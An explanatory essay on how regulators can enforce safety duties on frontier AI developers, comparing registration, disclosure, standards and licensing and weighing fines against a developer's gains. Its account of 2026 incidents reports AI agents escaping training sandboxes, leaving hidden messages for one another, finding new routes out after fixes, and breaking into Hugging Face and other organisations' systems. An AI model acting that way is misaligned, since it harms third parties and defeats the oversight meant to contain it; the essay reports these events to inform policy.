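# Enforcing safety rules on frontier AI developers: licences, sanctions and what makes them work

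## What a licence adds to regulation, and how enforcement works

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For years their safety practices rested mostly on voluntary promises. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to assess risks, publish safety plans or report serious incidents. Some politicians and developers have wanted to go further and require a licence, meaning official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing to the US Senate in 2023. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) weighed the idea against registration, disclosure and auditing.

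These laws have little effect unless someone enforces them. Enforcement covers everything a regulator does to detect violations, have them corrected and punish them. How much a regulator can do depends heavily on the kind of law it enforces.

### Four arrangements and one skipped test

Tarn, an invented company, has just trained a new model. Good practice is to spend two weeks testing whether the model can break into computer networks unaided. Tarn is behind a competitor, so it skips the test and releases the model.

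Under registration, Tarn files a form with a public authority giving the model's name, the computing power used to develop it and a contact. Guha and colleagues liken this to ticking a box. The government learns who is active and can respond when something goes wrong. A regulator can punish Tarn for a missing or false form, but it can do nothing about the test unless the form included a question about it.

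A duty to disclose requires Tarn to publish how it manages risk and to report certain incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 imposes such a duty, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the law as a compromise that favours transparency over regulatory control. If Tarn's published plan promised the test, the regulator has a case because Tarn misled the public. If the plan said openly that Tarn runs no such test, Tarn may well have complied, and any pressure has to come from customers, journalists and legislators.

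When developers have a duty to meet a standard, skipping the test can itself be a violation. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act works roughly this way for the most capable general-purpose models (the Act's term for models usable for many tasks). According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, providers of these models must assess and reduce risks, document safety tests and report serious incidents. A regulator can fine Tarn and order it to run the test. But the model has been on sale since Monday, and officials still have to notice and prove the omission.

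Guha and colleagues define licensing as authorisation for something the law otherwise prohibits. Tarn therefore has to apply before releasing its model, and the official does not grant the licence if the application lacks the test result. Releasing the model without a licence is unlawful whether or not the model is dangerous, and it is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. Tarn now loses revenue for each week it goes without the result. The regulator also keeps power over Tarn after release, because a licence can carry conditions and officials can suspend or revoke it.

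Tarn could still invent the test result under a licence. The regulator would find this as hard to detect as under the other arrangements, and it would also have approved the product.

According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a state needs a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for pre-release tests before it can issue licences, and setting these up would take months if not years. Guha and colleagues add two technical difficulties. A general-purpose model has no fixed use to test against, whereas engineers can base a crash test on real collisions. Developers also update their models frequently, sometimes in ways that change behaviour, so officials would have to decide which updates need new approval.

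Regulators can require a licence at different stages of an AI system's development and use. Builders of nuclear reactors need permission to construct a reactor and separate permission to operate it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses this as one model for AI, with developers making a safety case before development begins. Most of the AI proposals that Guha and colleagues reviewed would instead require the licence for deployment.

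Official labels are a poor guide to which arrangement a country has. American pesticide "registration" requires a detailed weighing of costs and benefits before approval, so it is in effect a licence. US policy on AI is similarly ambiguous. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes its statement that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the United States as having excluded mandatory licensing, but the clause says only that one section of the order does not authorise a licence, and Congress remains free to create one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that a licensing system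 already exists in practice, citing, among other things, the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models ten days after the order.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The first large enforcement cases against frontier developers concern two sets of events. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from reaching the outside world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents running on these models exploited an internal software-download service to reach the internet and leave one another messages. In July, agents looking for answers to a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data. OpenAI's monitoring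 raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The earliest break-in was in April. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

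### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement can fail because a rule does not cover the conduct that matters. California's law limits the term "catastrophic risk" to incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve a chemical or biological weapon, or cause losses above $1 billion. It requires incident reports only for deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so hacks like those of the summer may not have to be reported, as CalMatters points out. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the reporting duty. In Europe, the AI Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers the test incidents at all. The stage at which a licence is required also matters. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal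 one that OpenAI never meant to release, so a licence required only for release would not have covered it.

The next step is detection, which came late at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it went looking, and the two victims it managed to reach had noticed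 nothing. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, but did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports that a public authority discovered anything.

Officials then have to show that particular facts breach a particular duty, and they can fail because they lack access, technical skill or time. Even the basic chronology is disputed. OpenAI writes that its own alert led it to the Hugging Face connection, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Officials need internal records to settle this, and to determine fault. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an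 operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, and a regulator would have to decide whether the relevant duty concerned the test set-up, the monitoring or the model. In early December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, and that formal proceedings would follow that month or in January.

A finding may lead to a sanction, but the sanction can be too small to matter or come after the profit is spent. Officials may also impose no sanction because they fear the consequences for customers or diplomatic relations. Correction is a separate step because some sanctions punish without repairing anything.

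Corrections fail when they remove only the symptom, as OpenAI's response to the incident of 5 July shows, though no regulator was involved. Its security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the download service, which incidentally wiped the agents' message board. By 8 July agents had found a new way to the internet and set up another board. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has gone further and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at or above a set capability. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures are sensible, but they are the company's own, and a regulator that wanted to rely on them would have to check later that they were still running.

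Appeals protect firms from officials who misread the facts or exceed their powers. If a slow appeal suspends the penalty, however, a developer can continue the disputed conduct, possibly until the model is obsolete. If an order takes effect at once, a wrongly accused developer may lose its customers before a judge reviews the case. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that pre-release approval procedures already contain sufficient safeguards for an aggrieved developer. That holds only if the agency decides promptly, since a year's wait for a decision affects a developer much as a refusal would.

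### The range of sanctions

Few regulators hold every one of these powers. Roughly from mildest to harshest, they are:

- Warning: officials put on record that Tarn broke the rule. It costs Tarn little, but makes a harsher response easier to justify next time.
- Public finding: the regulator publishes the violation and leaves customers, insurers and investors to react.
- Corrective order: Tarn must run the missing test, or repair its monitoring, by a set date.
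- Fine: Tarn pays a fixed sum, an amount per violation or a share of its sales. The AI Act's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- Restitution and disgorgement: Tarn returns money to those it wronged, or gives up the profit it made from the violation. California seeks both from OpenAI, along with civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.
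- Injunction: a court orders Tarn to do something or stop doing it, and can punish disobedience as contempt.
- Limit on business: Tarn may keep operating but may not, say, take new customers or start a larger training run.
- Suspension: Tarn loses its permission until it has fixed the fault.
- Revocation: Tarn loses its permission for good. Where no licence exists there is nothing to revoke, and the nearest equivalent is an order to withdraw the model.

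An emergency shutdown order is meant to stop a danger, so officials may issue it before anyone has established a violation.

### What counts as success

Enforcement succeeds when it reduces harm at a tolerable cost. Guha and colleagues use a similar test, asking whether compliance has a reasonable chance of reducing the harm in question "at a feasible cost". A badly aimed rule fails that test even if everyone complies with it. For example, they found that browsing Wikipedia gave pointers on biological weapons much like those that students had obtained from chatbots in an hour, which suggests that controlling chatbots would have achieved little. The chatbots dated from 2023, so the comparison is no guide to the models of 2026. The costs include officials' salaries and delayed products, as well as less visible losses, such as safety research that never happens because outsiders cannot get access,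 or small companies that give up because only large ones can afford the paperwork.

The number of fines a regulator imposes is a poor measure of how often developers break the rules. Regulators in two countries could each impose five fines in a year, even if developers broke the rules ten times in one country and a hundred times in the other. The first regulator would have caught half the violations and the second only one in twenty. A year without fines is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that developers generally complied or that the regulator failed to detect violations.

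Counting disasters does not work well either, because the worst harms are rare. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2%, there would still be about an 82% chance of ten years without one, so a clean decade would be weak evidence that the rules were working. Regulators therefore have to look at smaller signals: how serious the near misses are, how often the same fault returns, who finds it and how long that takes. Nearly eight weeks passed between the OpenAI agents' first unintended internet access on 26 May and the alert of 19 July. A regulator that cut such a gap to a day would have achieved something even if it never fined anyone. These signals can also mislead. The more than 80 episodes of lost control that California cites against OpenAI come from the company's own reports, and a developer that looked less hard, or reported less candidly, would have a better-looking record.

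### Five views and four disputed questions

People who accept this definition of success still disagree about how to achieve it. Some think penalties must outweigh the gain from breaking a rule. Others would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. A third group favours supervision, in which officials examine a firm continuously and escalate sanctions if it does not respond. A fourth would rely on private auditors licensed by the government, and a fifth rejects licences for developers and relies on disclosure duties and lawsuits.

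Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether a regulator can find violations in time, a problem nuclear power has decades of experience with. The second is whether firms keep their promises after approval, which medicines regulators have had to find out. The third is whether authorities really use sanctions against firms that seem too important to close, and banking offers evidence on this. The fourth is whether a government can stop a model quickly and fairly. The main evidence on that is a single case, the US order against Anthropic in June 2026.

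## The case for penalties that outweigh the gain from breaking a rule

People who favour heavy penalties argue from the company's financial incentives. Tarn skipped its two-week test because an early release was worth money, so a regulator that wants the test done should make the penalty for skipping it larger than that gain. Tarn then has a reason to run the test even when no official is watching. The main attraction of this approach over licensing is that a company that follows the rules pays no penalty and does not have to wait for permission.

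The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its standard form. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice that people make by comparing costs and benefits. In the simplest version, a company that weighs only money complies when

p × F > g

Here g is the extra profit from breaking the rule rather than obeying it. For Tarn, that is the profit from selling the model earlier plus the saved cost of the test. F is what the company loses if the regulator succeeds against it, chiefly the fine. The probability that the company ends up paying is p, which depends on more than detection. Suppose officials discover half of all violations like Tarn's and prove 60% of those, and courts uphold 80% of the resulting fines. Then p is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. If the gain is $10 million, the fine has to exceed about $42 million, or $200 million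 if p is only 5%.

Becker also considered the cost of enforcement. Crime harms society but fighting it is expensive, so some level of enforcement makes the total loss as small as possible, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment* writes this total as the damage from offences, plus the cost of catching offenders, plus the social cost of the punishments. Fines have almost no social cost because the money only changes hands. Raising p requires inspectors and engineers, whereas raising a fine requires little more than a change in the law, so a government with few AI experts has a strong argument for large fines.

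A fine can be based on the company's gain or on the harm it causes. A fine of g/p removes the profit from every violation, while a fine equal to the harm divided by p would let a company break the rule whenever its gain exceeded the harm. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, shows that both are special cases of a more general rule, which also counts what it costs to change the level of punishment. For AI safety rules the gain is probably the better target, because Tarn's profit from two extra weeks of sales can at least be estimated, whereas nobody has a good estimate of the expected harm from one skipped test.

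### What the laws allow

Penalties in the American state laws are small, partly because legislators reduced them before the laws took effect. Amendments to California's Senate Bill 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also reduced the penalties in its RAISE Act, which were originally capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In both states, a large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes certain misleading statements, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue under the California law, according to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York text, published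 by the New York State Senate, also gives private parties no right to sue under the Act. Illinois' SB 315 is a similar law.

Several proposals would fine developers for each day of a violation. The best known in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, impose a daily penalty. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that developers would also have to share new models with the government before release, and that the two senators and Andy Kim tried to force a vote on the bill. A draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also has a daily penalty, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier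 AI Goes Federal*. In New York, PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a successor bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, reserves its heaviest penalties for companies that defy emergency orders, according to PRIA's *HR9925*.

Comparing such sums with a developer's revenue helps show whether they could matter. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That is about $192 million a day, or $133,000 a minute.

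| Law or bill | Status | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in revenue at $70 billion a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Fining powers since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days, if turnover was also $70 billion | European Commission's *Article 101* |
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes | Public.Law |
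| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 7.5 minutes, then 23 minutes | New York State Senate |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Introduced September 2026 | $250,000 per violation per day | Under 2 minutes for each day | Mills |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed November 2026 | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | 7.5 minutes, then 23 minutes, for each day | PYMNTS |
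| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft | $1 million a day | 7.5 minutes for each day | Future of Privacy Forum |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | $10 million for violating an emergency order, and up to 10 years in prison | 75 minutes, for the fine | PRIA |

Restoring California's original $10 million penalty would therefore not change much, since OpenAI would earn it back in 75 minutes. The state penalties may still be enough for duties that cost little to perform. If filing a report takes $200,000 of staff time, a $1 million penalty outweighs the saving from not filing once p exceeds 20%. But a developer that conceals an incident is usually trying to avoid bad publicity, which could cost it far more than $1 million.

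Developers can also face liability beyond these maximum penalties. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, relies on other statutes. The RAISE Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* mentions a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for certain filing failures.

### The 3% fine against a week's head start

The European ceiling is in a different class, and whether it deters depends on p. Here is a rough calculation for Tarn, which skips a safety test and releases its model one week early. The assumptions are:

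- Tarn earns $70 billion a year and earned the same last year.
- The new model brings in 20% of revenue, and half of that is profit.
- The week's sales are a pure gain, so Tarn would not have made them up later.
- The European Commission imposes the full 3%, and Tarn pays at once.
- Tarn suffers no other loss, keeps its profit from the extra week, and is indifferent to risk.

The week is then worth $70 billion ÷ 52 × 20% × 50%, or about $135 million, which is 6.4% of the $2.1 billion fine. The expected fine therefore outweighs the gain if Tarn expects to pay in more than about one case in sixteen.

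That does not seem an impossible target for a regulator. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, though, as changing them one at a time shows:

| Change to the assumptions | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Tarn gains two weeks | 13% |
| The Commission imposes half the maximum | 13% |
| Tarn pays three years later and discounts the future at 20% a year | 11% |
| Last year's turnover was only $20 billion | 22% |
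| The head start wins lasting customers worth $1 billion in profit | 48% |
| The gain is the whole company's revenue for a week | 64% |

The last row is an extreme case that shows the most a week's sales could be worth. The row above it is more worrying, because customers who build their products around one model are slow to switch. This is partly why developers race, and it means being first can be worth far more than the sales made during the head start. The adjustments also multiply together. If Tarn gains two weeks, the Commission imposes half the maximum and last year's turnover was $20 billion, p has to reach 90%.

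A $1 million penalty would fail this test even if Tarn were certain to pay it, because California would need to establish 135 separate violations to take back the profit from one week. The penalty section has no rule for counting a breach that continues for several days, so a court could perhaps multiply the penalty, but a developer deciding whether to skip a test has little reason to expect a court to multiply it by 135.

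Nobody can yet estimate p from experience, because the Commission gained its fining powers in August 2026 and had only issued requests for information by early December. It can separately fine a developer that refuses such a request (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Without that power, a developer could lower p by withholding evidence. But the maximum fine for refusing is the same 3% as for the violation itself, so a company with a serious violation to hide may lose little by refusing unless the Commission fines it for both.

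### Why last year's turnover is a poor yardstick

The European Commission's text bases the 3% ceiling on turnover in "the preceding financial year". The choice of year hardly matters for a mature company, but it lowers the effective ceiling for a fast-growing one. If Tarn's turnover was $20 billion last year and its revenue is now running at $70 billion a year, the ceiling is $600 million, which is 0.86% of current annual revenue, or about three days' worth. In general, if a company's revenue has multiplied by k since the reference year, a 3% ceiling amounts to 3% ÷ k of its current revenue.

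The lag can shrink if a case is slow. Under EU competition law, the ceiling on fines depends on turnover in the year before the decision. If the Commission reads Article 101 the same way, a case that takes two years would end with a ceiling based on a later, higher turnover, though Tarn would have had the use of the money for those two years.

It is harder to set effective penalties for companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that investors had valued at $32 billion. For a company with almost no revenue, Europe's maximum fine is €15 million, about 0.05% of that valuation. New York's heavier duties and its penalties would not cover such a company at all, because they apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According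 to the commentary, the FRONTIER Act would count spending on AI development as well as revenue, and would apply from the day a company crosses a threshold. RAISE Act 2.0 would also cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. These changes would bring more companies under the rules, but a bill could also use spending to set the size of the fine.

A ceiling based on turnover can also be too high. Under the interpretation in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, the percentage applies to the whole corporate group, so a conglomerate that earns most of its revenue from advertising faces a much higher ceiling than an AI company that makes the same model and commits the same violation. By the simple economic argument, this is a mistake, because neither the gain nor the harm depends on the advertising business. In practice it is a smaller problem than the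 lag, which can leave the ceiling too low for the Commission to impose a large enough fine. When the ceiling is too high, the Commission can still set a lower fine, and Article 101 requires it to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

### Fines too large to pay

In 1981, the legal scholar John Coffee described a "deterrence trap" in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*. When the chance of detection is low, the fine needed to deter a company may exceed everything it owns, and raising a fine beyond what the company can pay adds no deterrence. Fines large enough to threaten a company also hurt employees, customers and creditors who had no part in the violation.

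Tarn's $135 million gain from one week is far too small to create the trap. Even at a p of 1%, the necessary fine would be $13.5 billion, which would hurt a company of Tarn's size but which it could pay. The trap arises when a violation affects who wins the market. Suppose Tarn is worth $500 billion and believes that skipping its tests all year would add $50 billion to that value. With a p of 5%, the fine would have to be $1 trillion, which no court would impose and Tarn could not pay. Even a fine equal to Tarn's entire value would be enough only if regulators raised p above 10%.

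Very large fines also give companies a reason to hide violations, which the simple formula leaves out. If the chance of detection is 10% and the fine is $2.1 billion, halving that chance is worth $105 million to Tarn. Some of the cheapest ways to do so, such as keeping fewer records or running fewer internal checks, also make the models less safe. The usual remedy is a discount for companies that report themselves, but it has to be steep. A company with a 10% chance of being fined will confess, on purely financial grounds, only if confessing reduces the fine by more than 90%.

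### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it penalises, although Becker's formula implies that it should deter a little. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a few dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres rose, eventually to about twice the earlier rate, and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. The four centres that never had a fine saw no comparable change.

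One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and then came to see lateness as a service they could buy. In terms of the formula, a person complies when p × F + n > g, where n is the value they place on behaving properly. A small fine adds little to p × F and may remove most of n. Frontier developers plausibly have some n, since they employ safety researchers who care about the tests and made voluntary commitments before there was any penalty. If p is 10%, the expected cost of a $1 million penalty is $100,000, so even a slight weakening of those motives could outweigh it.

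It is doubtful how far this applies to companies, because the study concerned parents in one city and a tiny fine that they were certain to pay. A supporter of deterrence can also accept the finding and conclude that the fine was too low, since a fine of ten thousand shekels would presumably have brought the parents in on time. The study is a better argument against token fines than against fines in general, and it counts more against a flat fine of $1 million than against one of 3% of turnover. It also gives a reason to punish repeated violations more harshly, as New York does, because a fine that triples for a repeat violation looks less like a price.

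### Harms that no later fine can match

The RAISE Act and California's law both set the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion. A $1 million penalty is a thousandth of that. The 3% fine on $70 billion is about twice the threshold, but the damage could be much larger. Once losses exceed what a company is worth, it has no financial reason to prevent further losses, and by then it is too late to help the victims.

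The best reply is that a regulator can fine Tarn for the missing test before the model causes any harm. All the laws in the table attach penalties to earlier failures, such as an unpublished plan, a false statement or a broken safety commitment. But this works only if the regulator finds the omission early. Officials who must set a proportionate fine will also be tempted to set a low one, because if skipping a test has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster, 99 out of 100 such violations will look trivial in hindsight. People who find these difficulties decisive tend to prefer a licence.

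### Daily fines, surrendered profits and personal liability

A daily fine continues after officials have found the violation. From then on p is close to 100%, so the daily fine only has to exceed the profit from one more day. On the assumptions above, Tarn's extra profit is about $19 million a day. The Schatz-Warner rate of $250,000 is 1.3% of that, and the $3 million rate in RAISE Act 2.0 is 16%. Over 30 days at the higher rate, Tarn would pay $90 million in fines and make $577 million in extra profit. These rates could still make a developer hand over a missing report, which costs little to produce, but they would not make it withdraw a profitable model.

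Some bills set a minimum fine instead of a maximum, which lets a court go higher. A 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have set a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying a powerful model outside a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A 2026 Senate bill sets a minimum of $100,000 a day for developers that refuse to give the National Security Agency access for testing. The Attorney General must first give notice and allow seven days to comply, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. If the fine does not cover the days before the notice, a developer could sell an untested model until the notice arrived, comply within the seven days and pay nothing. A daily fine that runs from the start of the violation avoids this and gives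 the company a reason to correct the violation before anyone finds it.

Courts can also make a company surrender its profits. The amount grows with the gain, which avoids the problem of a flat penalty that is too small, but surrender cannot deter on its own. If Tarn returns its $135 million when caught and keeps it otherwise, it still gains on average whenever p is below 100%. Surrender works as a supplement to a fine. In the extreme case where the gain is a whole week's company revenue, adding surrender to the 3% fine lowers the necessary p from 64% to 39%. In practice, it is hard to prove how much of a developer's profit came from releasing a week early, and harder when the main gain is a higher share price or a lasting lead over competitors.

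Personal liability addresses the deterrence trap more directly, since a prison sentence does not depend on how much the company owns, and it applies to the people who make the decisions. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch date may risk a fine that shareholders will pay, but is unlikely to risk prison for the same bonus. The FRONTIER Act's ten-year maximum sentence applies only to violations of emergency orders, where the executive has received an explicit instruction and cannot easily plead ignorance. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could issue such orders to suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". RAISE Act 2.0 is milder and requires a senior officer to certify the company's filings, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody at the top knew.

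Criminal liability makes most sense for defying a direct order or lying to a regulator. Guilt is harder to assign for ordinary violations. Given how OpenAI missed its early warnings, a prosecutor would struggle to name one person there who knew enough to be culpable. Broad criminal liability could also lead managers to avoid learning about problems, which would be worse than the current situation.

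### Penalty size and certainty of detection

Evidence suggests that doubling the chance of getting caught and doubling the fine have different effects in practice, although the simple formula treats them as equivalent. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on ordinary crime, concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters much more than the severity of the punishment. Becker knew of the same pattern from people with judicial experience. His theory can explain it only if offenders like risk, which seems implausible for corporate legal departments. More likely, managers pay little attention to remote possibilities and discount penalties that arrive years later.

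There is less research on companies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a review by Sally Simpson, Melissa Rorie and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, found no consistent effect from punitive sanctions alone. Results were most promising where regulators combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. This is weak evidence against very large fines, because many of the penalties researchers have been able to study were small for the companies that paid them. A 3% fine on a frontier developer would be much larger relative to the company's size.

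Fines can work in some settings. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). One additional fine in a state reduced the violation rate there by about two-thirds the following year, and mills that had not been fined improved too. The mills apparently learned that the regulator was serious and raised their estimate of p. The first fine under the AI Act could have a similar effect on the few companies that build frontier models, even if it is well below the maximum. Until then, developers have good reason to estimate that p is low, given how the summer's incidents came to light.

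## The case for requiring permission before training or release

A fine works only if somebody catches Tarn breaking the rules. A licence depends less on detection, because Tarn cannot lawfully sell its model until it hands over the test result, and each week of delay costs it about $135 million in profit.

A licence also shifts the burden of proof from the government to the developer. This matters only when tests don't settle whether a model is safe. The model can then be released if the government has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe. Inconclusive results are likely to be common at the frontier. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed early argument for licensing, points out that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection.

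Requiring permission also gives the regulator more information, earlier. A company that receives a request for documents after release has an incentive to answer slowly, but an applicant that answers slowly delays its own revenue. If OpenAI had needed a licence for its internal training runs, an official could easily have asked beforehand whether the software that checks models' reasoning was switched on, provided the official had thought of the question.

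Finally, an agency can refuse an application with little more than a letter explaining why the evidence falls short, while a prosecutor needs months of investigation to bring a case. This advantage shrinks if the government wants the model for its own use or fears that a foreign competitor will get ahead.

Penalties are still necessary for lies such as an invented test result, but a licence gives Tarn more to lose. Suspending the new model would cost Tarn about $19 million a day in profit, so a 109-day suspension would cost as much as the maximum European fine.

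### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023, Altman proposed to the Senate a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would issue licences for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). The combination is awkward because a small facial recognition system and a frontier model pose very different risks and need different tests.

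Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious than either. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation seemed inadequate, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

Interest then faded. Fortune (2025) described Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025 as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. Hawley and Blumenthal also scaled back their proposals. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would forbid developers to release a large model unless they take part in a federal testing programme and supply whatever the Secretary of Energy requests, including the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine its behaviour). However, the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could still release a model that did terribly in the tests. The Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent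 system, including licensing requirements, so the bill is best understood as a way to gather the evidence needed for a real licensing system.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban systems that exceed human abilities and pause advanced development until a new federal body has rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need authorisation to build or distribute advanced models and separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. They could also lose their authorisation and forfeit assets connected to a violation. The bill remains in committee.

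A bipartisan Senate draft would take a middle course by letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The government could also stop a release (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Developers would bear some of the burden of proof, but only when an official asks.

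Anthropic's draft bill, which the company confirmed in October, leaves the burden of proof with the government. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Developers would have to test their models, but a model would normally be released if its test was inconclusive.

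Congress has passed none of these. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but AP expects them to struggle, partly because President Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). His administration has nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported in late June that OpenAI was waiting for government approval to release GPT-5.6.

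### What a working licence would contain

Most of the proposals leave the details to a future agency. A workable design can be assembled from their better parts, with illustrative numbers where they give none:

- **Trigger:** A company needs a licence before training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the line in both the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It also needs one if it has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, which catches developers that get by with less computing power.
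- **Scope:** One licence covers the company's training and internal use of models. Each model then needs separate permission for release.
- **Evidence:** For the company licence, Tarn shows how it protects its weights from theft, monitors its models and handles incidents. Before a large training run, it submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. For release, it adds the results of tests for specified dangerous capabilities, some of them run by evaluators whom the agency chooses.
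- **Conditions:** Tarn keeps its monitoring on, preserves logs and reports serious incidents within 72 hours.
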